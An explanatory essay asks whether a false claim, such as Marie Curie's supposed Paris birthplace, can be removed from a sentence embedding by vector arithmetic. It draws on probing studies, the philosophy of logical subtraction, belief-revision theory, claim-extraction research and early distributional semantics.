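# Can one false claim be subtracted from a sentence's vector?

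## The task: taking one false claim out of a sentence's vector

Language models and search systems convert text into vectors, which are lists of numbers they can compute with. A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence. A claim, or proposition, is a unit of content that can be true or false on its own, and most sentences contain more than one. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) uses 6,093 Wikipedia sentences from an annotated corpus, which contain about four claims each on average. If one claim in a sentence is false, it would be convenient to remove it from the vector by simple arithmetic and leave the others unchanged. Whether that is possible depends on how encoders, the models that produce embeddings, combine claims.

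The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes" contains a false claim about Curie's birthplace, which was Warsaw, and a true claim about her prizes. An ideal edit would turn this sentence's vector into the one that the same encoder produces for "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". That shorter sentence is the remainder, meaning what should be left after the birthplace claim is removed. The remainder is easy to write down here but harder in other sentences, and philosophers study the general problem under the name of logical subtraction.

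### From words to one vector

An encoder first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token starts with a vector that the model learned in training. The network's layers then adjust that vector based on the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, so a fifteen-token sentence in a 28-layer model produces 420 hidden states.

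The encoder then has to reduce the hidden states to a single vector. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, add an end marker to the text and use the last layer's hidden state at that marker, which gives 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers depending on model size. The encoder in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) instead passes the hidden states through one more linear layer and averages them. Averaging does not make the embedding a sum of separate claims, because the layers have already mixed information between tokens. The hidden states over "won two Nobel Prizes" can carry information about Paris, and dropping the false clause's tokens from the average would not remove that information.

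### Similarity, probes and AUC

Suppose an encoder gave the prize claim the vector (1, 2), the birthplace claim (2, 0), and the full Curie sentence their sum, (3, 2).

Embedding models learn to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors (Baidya, 2026, *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*). It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. The full sentence (3, 2) and the prize claim (1, 2) score about 0.87.

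A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a vector's entries to detect a property. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as Wh + b, where h is the vector, W holds the weights and b is a constant. In the toy example, a probe for the birthplace claim could have weights (1, 0) and constant −2. A score above zero counts as "present", so the claim is present in the full sentence, which scores 3 − 2 = 1, and absent from the prize claim alone, which scores −1. In practice, researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. The probes in that paper identified the subject, verb and object of simple sentences from the sentences' embeddings with high accuracy.

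A probe that detects the birthplace claim would show that the information is there in readable form, but not that the claim has its own direction, which an editor could remove without disturbing anything else. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which data generated from two known quantities passed through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly, even though a linear function of the two quantities accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the network's output. The simulation used no text, but the same caution applies to sentence vectors.

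Researchers usually score probes and other classifiers by AUC, which *LxCIM* (2025) describes as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two sentences with the claim score 1 and 3, and two without it score 0 and 2, the sentence with the claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

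### Subtraction and projection

Subtraction takes a fixed vector away. In the toy example, (3, 2) − (2, 0) = (1, 2), which is exactly the prize claim.

Projection sets to zero whatever component a vector has along a chosen direction. For a vector x and a direction c, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) gives the formula

x − (x · c / ‖c‖²) c

where x · c is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and ‖c‖ is the length of c. With x = (3, 2) and c = (2, 0), the fraction is 6/4, so the operation takes away 1.5 times c, or (3, 0), and leaves (0, 2). That is too much. The prize claim had a component of 1 along the same direction, and it went out with the rest.

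Subtraction goes wrong in a different case, when the sentence never made the claim. Two unrelated sentences might have the vectors (0, 2) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Projecting out (2, 0) leaves both unchanged. Subtracting (2, 0) gives (−2, 2) and (−2, −1), whose cosine is about 0.32, so the sentences now look mildly related. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The experimenters subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the vectors of an English sentence and its paraphrase, and the English pair became strongly similar. They attribute this to the early layers, where the English vectors had almost no component along the Spanish one, so subtracting it gave both a new direction in common.

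### What additivity would mean for claims

Subtraction worked on the Curie toy only because the numbers made the full sentence the sum of its claims. The assumption that real encoders behave this way is called additive composition. For two claims p and q, with E(p) for the vector of p, it is the equation

E(p and q) = E(p) + E(q)

A looser version allows weights and a constant:

E(p and q) = a·E(p) + b·E(q) + k

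The weights a and b let one claim count for more than the other, and an encoder that averages would have weights near one half. The constant k is a vector representing what all sentence embeddings share. If these quantities are known, the editor can delete the false claim by subtracting a·E(p) and k from the full sentence's vector, then dividing by b. This is harder if the weights vary between sentences, because the editor then has to estimate them for each sentence.

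*Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) defines the vector of an edit as the embedding of the sentence with the edit minus the embedding without it. This is a sensible way to weigh corrections, which is the paper's purpose. Applied to the Curie example, it defines the birthplace vector as the embedding of the full sentence minus the embedding of "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". Subtracting this vector from the full sentence's embedding gives exactly the embedding of the shorter sentence with any encoder, because the vector was defined as the difference between the two. Additivity is therefore a meaningful claim only if the same vector also works on other sentences, for example by removing Paris from "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, studied radioactivity".

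Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) test this kind of carrying over in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They model an embedding as the sum of one learned vector per attribute, fit those vectors with one combination of attributes held out, and predict the embedding of the missing combination. But their attributes for sentences are labels such as "location" or "genre", which cannot be true or false. Claims are harder because they tie a property to someone, as "Curie was born in Paris" ties a birthplace to Curie.

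Even a decomposition that works leaves part of the vector unaccounted for. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) writes a single token's vector as a sum of feature contributions plus an error term, and erases a concept by subtracting that concept's contributions. Subtracting more than the computed amount often erased the concept better, perhaps because the computed contributions had missed part of it.

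### Why a linear answer would be useful

Subtracting one 4,096-number vector from another takes 4,096 subtractions, far less computation than another pass through a model with billions of parameters. If additivity held, one birthplace vector would also work for every stored sentence with the same mistake. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers already use the directions they find with probes both to measure hidden states and to change them. People could therefore inspect the edit by using the same direction to check that the claim was present before it and absent after it.

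The obvious alternative to a linear edit is to delete the claim's words and encode the sentence again. Anyone who has the text can do this, and most people have it, since vector databases, as Baidya describes them, store embeddings alongside their source documents. Another alternative is to give each claim its own vector. *Sub-Sentence Encoder* (2023) describes a model that takes a sentence, along with masks that mark which tokens belong to which proposition, and produces a separate vector for each proposition. A claim can then be removed by discarding its vector. The linear edit therefore matters most when neither alternative is available, either because the text is gone and only one vector is left, or because the vector is a hidden state inside a model that is still computing.

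### Deleting, negating, replacing, and erasing the verdict

"Removing" a false claim can mean at least four things.

| Edit | What the edited vector should represent |
|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. |
| Negate the claim | Marie Curie, who was not born in Paris, won two Nobel Prizes. |
| Replace the claim | Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes. |
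| Erase the verdict | The original sentence, Paris included, with no readable sign that part of it is false. |

Deleting, negating and replacing the false claim all produce a true sentence, so checking only for truth cannot distinguish them. Deletion leaves Curie's birthplace unspecified, negation rules out one city, and replacement names another.

The notation adds to the confusion because a minus sign is also commonly used to mean "not". *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) uses averaging for "and" and vector difference for "not" in its ordinary vector baselines, which it tests on 600 pairs of a premise and a compound hypothesis. The baselines reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.91 on "and" but only 0.49 to 0.69 on "not" (0.5 is chance). Subtraction therefore did poorly as negation in this test, but the test doesn't cover deletion, where the vector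 is supposed to contain the claim already and should encode neither the claim nor its negation after the subtraction.

Replacing a false claim takes more knowledge than deleting it, because the editor must know the right answer as well as that the claim is wrong. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) uses replacement on language models. If a model answers that Watts Humphrey attended Trinity College and the desired answer is the University of Michigan, the method uses the hidden states for the two statements to compute an edit vector that leads from the current answer towards the desired one.

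Unlike the other edits, erasing the verdict removes nothing about Curie. In some models, a probe can separate true statements from false ones along a truth direction in the hidden states. Projecting that direction away may stop the probe from flagging the sentence but leave the Paris claim in place. For anyone who wanted the falsehood gone, this is arguably worse than no edit, because the probe no longer flags a false claim that is still there.

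### Three conditions of success

A successful deletion removes the false claim, preserves every other claim, and leaves a vector that a search index, a classifier or a decoder can use as it would use the embedding of a real sentence. It is easy to meet only some of these conditions. Setting every number to zero removes the false birthplace claim, but it also removes the prizes and leaves a vector with no direction, so its cosine similarity to other vectors is undefined. Doing nothing preserves the prizes and keeps the vector usable, but the false claim about Paris remains.

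A high cosine between the edited vector and the vector of the remainder is weak evidence that the edit worked, because an edit that did nothing could also score high. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took 8,327 test passages and had a language model change a single fact in each, for instance turning a magnesium surface into a beryllium one. An off-the-shelf embedding model gave the original and altered passages an average cosine of 0.9919, while faithful but much longer rewrites averaged only 0.8269. The passages ran to about 116 words, so one fact affects their vectors less than it would affect the Curie sentence's. Cosine can also fail to detect negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of a funding notice that differed only by the words "very well" had a cosine of 0.96, and the cosine was 0.98 after one of them was negated.

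An entailment judge, a classifier trained to detect whether one text follows from another, is much better at telling which claims a sentence contains. The one Li and colleagues used classified whether a claim belonged to a sentence with 92.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.977. But it works only on text, so an edited vector must be converted back into words before the judge can be applied.

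## Deciding which claim to remove and what should remain

The remainder of the Curie sentence was easy to write down. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the standard example of a harder case in his *Philosophical Investigations* (section 621). When a man raises his arm, his arm goes up. Wittgenstein asks what is left after subtracting the fact that the arm goes up from the fact that the man raises it.

The usual answer is that the man tried to raise his arm. The philosopher Stephen Yablo objects in *Explanation, Extrapolation, and Existence* (2012) that a gust of wind could blow the arm up while he was trying. He would then have tried, and his arm would have gone up, but he wouldn't have raised it. "Trying effectively" includes too much, since it already implies that the arm goes up. Audi, in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, considers the answer that an intention caused the movement and finds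 it too simple.

Robert Jaeger argued in 1973 that the question wrongly assumes there is only one remainder. Exactly one number gives 5 when added to 2, but many statements give "he raises his arm" when joined to "his arm goes up". Yablo quotes this argument in *Semantic Arithmetic* and finds it plausible. But it can't fully explain the difficulty, because easy cases also have more than one possible remainder. Everyone agrees that subtracting "snow is cold" from "snow is cold and white" leaves "snow is white", even though "snow is white and cold" and "snow is white if it is cold" would also restore the original.

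### The weakest remainder

In a passage that Yablo quotes, J. L. Hudson proposed in 1975 that when a claim Q is removed from a sentence P, the remainder R should meet three conditions. P should imply R, R and Q together should imply P, and neither R nor Q should imply the other. If several statements meet these conditions, Hudson picks the weakest.

The weakest candidate for what remains is "if Q then P", in the logician's sense of "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. Suppose R is a candidate, meaning that R and Q together imply P. Then whenever R is true, either Q is false or P is true, so the conditional is true. Every candidate therefore implies the conditional. The conditional is itself a candidate, because together with Q it implies P.

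Here are three candidates for the Curie sentence, all of which restore the original when the birthplace claim goes back in.

| Candidate remainder | Fault |
|---|---|
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | None |
| Curie was born in Paris and won two Nobel Prizes. | Still contains the false claim |
| If Curie was born in Paris, she was born there and won two Nobel Prizes. | True whatever she won |

Hudson chooses the conditional in the last row, but when the removed claim is false, this kind of remainder no longer commits anyone to the rest of the sentence. Curie was not born in Paris, so the conditional is true no matter how many prizes she won. It would still be true with "nine" in place of "two".

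### Yablo's and Fine's alternatives

One repair is to require the remainder to be logically independent of the removed claim, so that each could be true or false whether or not the other is true. Yablo attributes a similar requirement to Jaeger and gives two counterexamples.

In the first example, a man at a party reports that some people have arrived but no one he likes. He then remembers that he hasn't checked the basement and takes back the second part. This clearly leaves the claim that some people have arrived. Yet the two parts are not independent, because they can't both be false. If nobody has arrived, then nobody he likes has arrived.

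In the second example, someone says "your dog Rex barks too much" and then withdraws the claim that Rex barks too much. Only the claim that the dog is Rex should remain. But "your dog barks too much" passes the independence test, since the listener could have owned a different dog, so the test would keep the complaint that the speaker withdrew. The same mistake could occur with the Curie sentence, because its claims also share a subject.

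Yablo's own test depends on why a statement is true or false. A consequence of P is free of Q if it could have had the same truth value for the same reason even if Q's had been the opposite. "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" passes because it is true in virtue of the awards of 1903 and 1911, which could have gone to a woman born in Paris. "Your dog barks too much" fails because it is true partly in virtue of Rex barking too much. The conditional with nine prizes also fails, since it is true only because Curie was not born in Paris. The remainder is the sum of all the Q-free consequences of P, provided that adding Q to them gives P again. If it doesn't, the subtraction is undefined.

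Yablo later turned this into a rule for cases where Q is false. The remainder is true if some fact guarantees "if Q then P" without ruling out Q, and no such fact guarantees "if Q then not P". It is false in the reverse case. The rule gives the verdicts an editor would want for both Curie sentences. Her two awards guarantee that if she was born in Paris the whole sentence is true, and they don't rule out a Paris birth, so the remainder is true. For the nine-prize version, the fact that she won only two guarantees the opposite, so the remainder is false.

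The rule also explains why some claims are easier to subtract than others. "These triangles are congruent" minus "they are the same size" leaves "they are similar", which is just as easy to check for triangles of different sizes. "The tomato is scarlet" minus "the tomato is red" leaves nothing that applies to a green tomato, because the only thing that makes a red tomato scarlet is its being scarlet. Wittgenstein's example, "he raised his arm" minus "his arm went up", falls between these two. If the man is dead, he fails to raise his arm for reasons well beyond the arm's not moving, so the remainder is false. If he is alive and tries but fails, the remainder most likely has no truth value.

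In the earlier account, even whether a remainder exists can depend on the facts. Yablo subtracts "there are magic beans" from "I have the magic beans in my pocket". If the pocket is empty, the remainder is "I have at least one magic bean in my pocket", which is false because the pocket is empty. If magic beans are in the pocket, the statement is true partly because they exist, so the subtraction is undefined. Subtracting a fixed vector gives the same output whether or not the pocket is empty.

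Kit Fine analyzes remainders using truthmakers, the pieces of the world that make a statement true. A truthmaker for a conjunction combines a truthmaker for each conjunct. Roughly, the remainder's truthmakers are what must be added to a truthmaker for Q to get one for P. In the Curie sentence, that is the two awards. Her not being born in Paris isn't part of what would make the full sentence true, so the troublesome conditional doesn't arise.

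Neither account guarantees that every subtraction will succeed. The philosopher Mark Colyvan, whose objections Yablo answers in his 2012 paper, doubted that a physical theory always has content left once its mathematics is removed. Yablo compares this worry to writing the hobbits out of *The Lord of the Rings*. In *If-Thenism* (2017), Yablo proposed reading some "if" statements as the surplus of one claim over another. *The Limits of Subtraction* (2017), a commentary on that proposal, replied that in some cases nothing interesting is left.

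### How much goes with the claim

The false claim "Curie was born in Paris" implies another false claim, that she was born in France, and a true one, that she was born in Europe. The remainder "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" leaves out all three claims. A more cautious editor might keep the claim that she was born in Europe.

The logic of subtraction allows both choices, but deciding between them requires extra information. In *When Hyperpropositions Meet*, Fuhrmann (1999) attaches to each proposition a set of further propositions that fixes the order in which someone may retreat from it. Here the order might run from Paris to France to Europe to no birthplace at all. Subtraction removes part of the content by moving along that order. Someone editing a vector has to make the same choice, and the coordinates alone do not determine it.

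The editor does not have to preserve everything a sentence implies. Yablo's *Aboutness* (2014) distinguishes the parts of a statement from its mere consequences. "Snow is white" is part of "snow is white and expensive". "Snow is white" also implies "snow is white or expensive", but that is not one of its parts, and someone who calls snow white has not said that it is white or expensive. Since adding "or" can produce endless consequences, a workable test of preservation has to concentrate on parts.

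### Giving up a belief and taking it back

Theories of belief change face the same problem on a larger scale, because they deal with everything a person believes. The standard theory dates from 1985 and goes by the initials of its creators, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (AGM). It represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains all of its own logical consequences. Contraction, K ÷ q, gives up the belief q without adopting its negation. Expansion, K + q, adds q and whatever follows. AGM's postulate of recovery says

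K ⊆ (K ÷ q) + q

so that someone who gives up q and then accepts it again gets back everything they believed before. Jaeger made the same demand of single statements when he required the remainder and the subtracted claim to add up to the original.

*Belief Change* (Fermé and Hansson, 2018) gives an example where this seems right. A man believes he has his latchkey, but he doesn't find it in his usual pocket and stops believing he has it. Half a second later he finds the key, and the old belief returns.

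They also give an example where recovery seems wrong. A woman believes that Cleopatra had a son, and therefore that Cleopatra had a child. She receives information that makes her give up the belief in a child, so she must also give up the belief in a son. Then she learns from another source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery now requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had a son, though nobody has told her the child's sex. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* counts this among the most convincing counterexamples, and a review of *Recovery recovered* (2001) calls recovery the most controversial of AGM's postulates for contraction.

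The weak conditional causes the trouble again. Adding "Cleopatra had a child" can bring back the son only if the contracted beliefs already implied "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". Recovery therefore requires the believer to keep that conditional, which is Hudson's remainder. The requirement disappears if the theory stores only a list of explicit beliefs, without their consequences. If the list contains just "Cleopatra had a son", giving up the belief that she had a child means deleting that entry. Adding "Cleopatra had a child" afterwards makes it the only entry on the list.

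Vector subtraction satisfies recovery automatically. In the toy example, (3, 2) − (2, 0) + (2, 0) returns (3, 2), and the same holds for any two vectors, whatever they represent. If an editor subtracts the vector for "Cleopatra had a child" from the vector for "Cleopatra had a son", adding it back restores the original vector. Anyone who knows what was subtracted can therefore recover the information about the son from the edited vector. Projection, however, turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), and adding (2, 0) then gives (2, 2), so part of the original is permanently lost.

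### Which claims come away cleanly

Grammar gives a rough guide to whether a false claim has a clean remainder.

| Position of the false content | Example | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunct | Curie won two Nobel Prizes and was born in Paris. | Curie won two Nobel Prizes. |
| Non-restrictive clause | Curie, who was born in Paris, studied radioactivity. | Curie studied radioactivity. |
| Restrictive modifier | Every laureate who was born in Paris was a chemist. | None: the modifier is not a claim |
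| Presupposition | The King of France sits in this chair. | A French king sits in this chair. |
| Under "believes" | Pierre believed that Curie was born in Paris. | None: the sentence can be true as it stands |
| Under "because" | Curie spoke French because she was born in Paris. | Curie spoke French. |

Conjuncts are the easiest claims to remove, though a sentence can behave like a conjunction without containing "and". For example, Yablo points out that subtracting "I have two children" from "both my children play soccer" leaves "all my children play soccer".

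A non-restrictive clause, the kind set off by commas, adds a claim about someone the sentence has already identified. Deleting the clause usually does no harm, but later words may depend on it. If an editor cuts the clause from "Curie, who was born in Paris, often went back there", the result is "Curie often went back there", and "there" no longer refers to anything. The editor has to remove the claim that she was born in Paris but keep the city's name.

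The restrictive modifier in "every laureate who was born in Paris was a chemist" looks almost identical, but it limits the statement to laureates born in Paris without asserting that any particular person was born there. Deleting it gives "every laureate was a chemist", a much stronger statement that does not follow from the original. That breaks Hudson's first condition, that P should imply R. An editor who subtracted a "born in Paris" vector wherever a probe detected one could therefore make a sentence's claim stronger.

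A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "the King of France" takes for granted that France has a king. Yablo argues that whether anything is left without the presupposition depends on the rest of the sentence. The empty chair is enough to make "a French king sits in this chair" false, and it could be just as empty if France had a king, so this remainder is well defined. "The King of France is bald" has no such remainder, because "a French king is bald" is false only because France has no king, and that is the presupposition being subtracted. Yablo offers this to explain why the sentence about the chair strikes people as false and the one about baldness as neither true nor false. He admits that he can't explain why "the King of France exists" counts as false.

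"Pierre believed that Curie was born in Paris" may accurately report what Pierre thought, so replacing Paris with Warsaw could make a true report false. But "Pierre knew that Curie was born in Paris" does imply that she was born there, because nobody can know a falsehood. Subtracting that claim raises Wittgenstein's problem again. Jaeger listed knowing next to arm-raising among his cases, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge doesn't divide into an inner part and an outer part.

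The example sentence truly claims that Curie spoke French and falsely states where she was born. "Because" adds a third claim, that her birthplace explains her French. Removing the birthplace also removes this explanation, and adding the birthplace back doesn't restore it. The subtraction fails by Jaeger's standard, although most editors would accept "Curie spoke French" as the remainder.

### Do people agree on the claims?

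The examples so far came with their claims listed, but for real text someone has to draw up the list. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan et al., 2025) uses such lists to detect unsupported statements in model output, and treats a sentence as equivalent to the union of its sub-claims. It scores a list for soundness, the share of listed claims that follow from the sentence, and for completeness, which is 1 if the list covers everything in the sentence and 0 otherwise. For the "because" sentence, a list with only "Curie spoke French" and "Curie was born in Paris" would be sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the explanation.

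PropSegmEnt, the annotated corpus behind the Wikipedia sentences that Li and colleagues used, shows how far people agree on which propositions a sentence contains. Three annotators split each sentence into propositions by marking the words that belong to each. Over 1,617 pairs of annotators in the test portion, the numbers of propositions they found had a rank correlation of 0.735, where 1 means they ranked the sentences identically. Their counts for the same sentence differed by about two on average, a large gap when the typical sentence has three or four propositions. Counts are also a lenient measure of agreement, since two people can both find four claims in a sentence and disagree about what they are.

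In this corpus, 67.9% of propositions were also not contiguous in the text. In the Curie sentence, for example, the prize claim consists of "Marie Curie" and "won two Nobel Prizes", with the birthplace in between. The two claims share their subject, so deleting every word of the birthplace claim would also remove the subject of the prize claim. An edit that works on hidden states position by position has the same problem.

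Claims also have no natural size. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, consider the statement that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim per state, and these can be split further, into "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They see no clear endpoint and do not compare extraction methods by the size of their claims. Deleting a claim, however, requires a stopping point. If California never had a ban, the editor should remove the claim that it did, but keep "California exists" and "at least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban", which is still true because of New York.

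People need practice even to judge whether a sentence contains a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was only 0.44 when they first practised. It rose to 0.72 by the last round, and to 0.86 for the labels they were confident about.

### Making a claim stand alone

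A claim taken out of its sentence may lose information it needs. Li and colleagues distinguish between what a sentence implies in isolation and what it expresses given the surrounding document. "He began his acting career in short films" does not by itself establish that Timothée Chalamet is an actor, but it does in an article about him. Before removing a false claim about Chalamet from this sentence's vector, an editor must decide whether the vector represents him or only an unidentified "he".

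Metropolitansky and Larson found that a claim can also look complete when it isn't. Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, where a host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations. "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well alone, but a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. An editor who trusted that verdict would delete a true claim. But a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount looks incomplete and needs no repair, because only one court could be meant. Their test is to write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, check both versions against evidence, and count missing context as a fault if it changes the verdict.

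The extraction system Claimify adds implied context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets separate inferred content from what the sentence states, so an editor could use them to see which details an embedding of the original sentence might not contain.

Some sentences can be read as making different sets of claims. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that both companies made both advances, or that each made one. If AI did nothing for renewable energy at Company B, the first reading contains a false claim to remove, but the second may be entirely true. Claimify extracts nothing from such a sentence unless the context shows which reading is meant. An encoder that receives only the sentence produces the same vector for both readings.

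## Adding and subtracting word vectors: the evidence from distributional semantics

Even when an editor knows which claim to remove, subtraction will work only if the encoder combined the claims by something close to addition. Researchers first tested whether meanings combine this way on two-word phrases, in distributional semantics, the field that derives a word's meaning from the words that appear near it. The field offers the clearest successes of vector addition and an explanation for them.

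### From word counts to vectors

Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, describes the basic method of building a word's vector by counting how often each word on a chosen list of context words appears near it in a large body of text. Each count is one entry in the vector. "Boat" and "ship" get similar vectors because both appear near "sail" and "sea".

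Raw counts mostly show which context words are common. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, correct for this by dividing two probabilities. For a target word t and a context word c, the entry is

p(c | t) / p(c)

which is the probability of finding c near t, divided by the probability of c overall. A value of 10 means that c is ten times as likely near the target as elsewhere, and a value of 1 means that the two words have nothing to do with each other. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other.

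### Ways to combine two words

The standard worked example uses five context words. "Practical" has the vector [0 6 2 10 4] and "difficulty" has [1 8 4 4 0]. The table shows the result of applying each of five composition functions to "practical difficulty", and whether someone who knows the vector for "difficulty" can recover the vector for "practical" from that result.

| Function | Result | Recovering "practical" |
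|---|---|---|
| Addition | [1 14 6 14 4] | Exact, by subtraction |
| Weighted addition (0.4 and 0.6) | [0.6 7.2 3.2 6.4 1.6] | Exact, if the weights are known |
| Componentwise multiplication | [0 48 8 40 0] | The last entry is lost |
| Tensor product | All 25 pairwise products | Exact, by division |
| Circular convolution | 116, 50, 66, 62 and 80 | A noisy copy, for random vectors |

(The paper prints 5.6 as the second entry of the weighted sum, but 2.4 + 4.8 is 7.2.)

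Multiplication is intuitively appealing because the product is large only where both words have large entries, so each vector emphasizes the relevant parts of the other. Addition combines everything in both vectors. But Mitchell and Lapata (2008) acknowledge in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* that multiplying by zero destroys information. Dividing the product of "practical" and "difficulty", [0 48 8 40 0], by "difficulty" recovers the first four entries of "practical" (0, 6, 2 and 10), but the last would be zero divided by zero. That entry was 4, and the product would be the same if it had been 400.

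The tensor product, which cognitive scientists proposed as a way to bind properties to things, keeps the product of every entry in one vector with every entry in the other. In the example, its first column is the vector for "practical", because the first entry of "difficulty" is 1. But it squares the number of entries, so two vectors of 2,000 entries produce a table of four million. Circular convolution adds up these products in groups to bring the result back to the original size. An inverse operation then returns a noisy version of either word's vector if the entries are random, which word counts are not.

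In 2001, the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed adding a third vector, for a word similar to the phrase's main word. If that word is "problem" [2 15 7 9 1], the vector for "practical difficulty" becomes [3 29 13 23 5]. Subtracting "difficulty" then leaves [2 21 9 19 5], which is "practical" plus "problem". An editor would face the same trouble with any encoder that adds associations of its own, because knowing the words in the text is not enough to know what went into the sum.

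Another function, dilation, stretches one word's vector along the direction of the other by a factor λ. Setting λ to zero gives the projection formula, which Dominic Widdows used as a "not" for word vectors.

### Comparing the functions with human judgement

To find out which composition function works best, Mitchell and Lapata collected similarity ratings for pairs of phrases from the British National Corpus. Some pairs were close in meaning, such as "vast amount" and "large quantity", and others were not, such as "practical difficulty" and "cold air". There were 108 pairs for each of three phrase types, and 204 people rated them from 1 to 7. Mitchell and Lapata then used each function to compute vectors for the phrases, and correlated the cosine between each pair's vectors with the ratings.

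They did this with two kinds of word vector. The count vectors had 2,000 entries, computed with the formula above from the five words on either side of the word. The topic vectors came from a model that groups words into 100 topics, and each entry gives the probability of the word under one topic.

| | Counts: adj.–noun | Counts: noun–noun | Counts: verb–object | Topics: adj.–noun | Topics: noun–noun | Topics: verb–object |
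|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Weighted addition | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Tensor product | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Circular convolution | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Main word only | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Human agreement | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

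The human row shows how well one person's ratings matched everyone else's, so it is roughly the best score we can expect from a model. With count vectors, multiplication clearly did better than addition on all three phrase types. With topic vectors it no longer did better, and for adjective–noun phrases it did much worse. Most entries in a topic vector are zero or close to it, so multiplying two of them loses much of their content. Even for two-word phrases, then, whether words "combine by addition" depends on what the entries of the vectors stand for.

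The best weights also varied with the type of phrase. With count vectors, they were 0.88 and 0.12 for adjective–noun phrases, 0.32 and 0.68 for noun–noun phrases, and 0.31 and 0.69 for verb–object phrases. Anyone subtracting a word would first have to know the phrase's grammar, and would need different weights for topic vectors.

The main-word-only method represents "practical difficulty" by the vector for "difficulty" and ignores "practical". On adjective–noun phrases it scored 0.43, better than addition and only slightly worse than multiplication. So a method can do well on this test while leaving out one of the two words, and a good score doesn't show that the vector contains both words, let alone that either could be removed.

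Mitchell and Lapata similarly admit that their vectors "cannot be broken down into parts which can be independently interpreted". The vector for "difficulty" can be subtracted exactly from [1 14 6 14 4], but only if we already know which vector to subtract and that it was added. Neither fact can be recovered from the sum, because [1 14 6 14 4] is also the sum of [1 7 3 7 2] and [0 7 3 7 2], and of infinitely many other pairs.

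### Why adding vectors can act like "and"

Google researchers gave the best-known explanation of why addition works at all. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained word vectors with the skip-gram model, which learns to predict the words around a given word instead of counting them. It makes the probability of a context word c near a word w proportional to

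exp(u_c · v_w)

where v_w is the vector of w and u_c is a second vector for c. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b), adding the vectors of two words multiplies the probabilities that each assigns to c.

Suppose that "boat" has a probability of 0.20 near "river" and 0.01 near "Russian", that "Kremlin" has 0.01 and 0.20, and that "Volga" has 0.10 for both. Each word's two probabilities average about 0.10, but their product is 0.010 for "Volga" and 0.002 for the other two. Multiplication favours words that are likely near both "river" and "Russian", and in that sense the sum of the vectors behaves like "and".

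Adding word vectors gave encouraging but imprecise results. The nearest entry to "Vietnam" plus "capital" was Hanoi, and the nearest to "Czech" plus "currency" was the koruna. But the nearest to "Russian" plus "river" was Moscow, with the Volga second. Some phrases also have meanings that aren't the sum of their words' meanings. "Air Canada" is an airline, which neither "air" nor "Canada" suggests, so Mikolov and colleagues trained separate vectors for such phrases.

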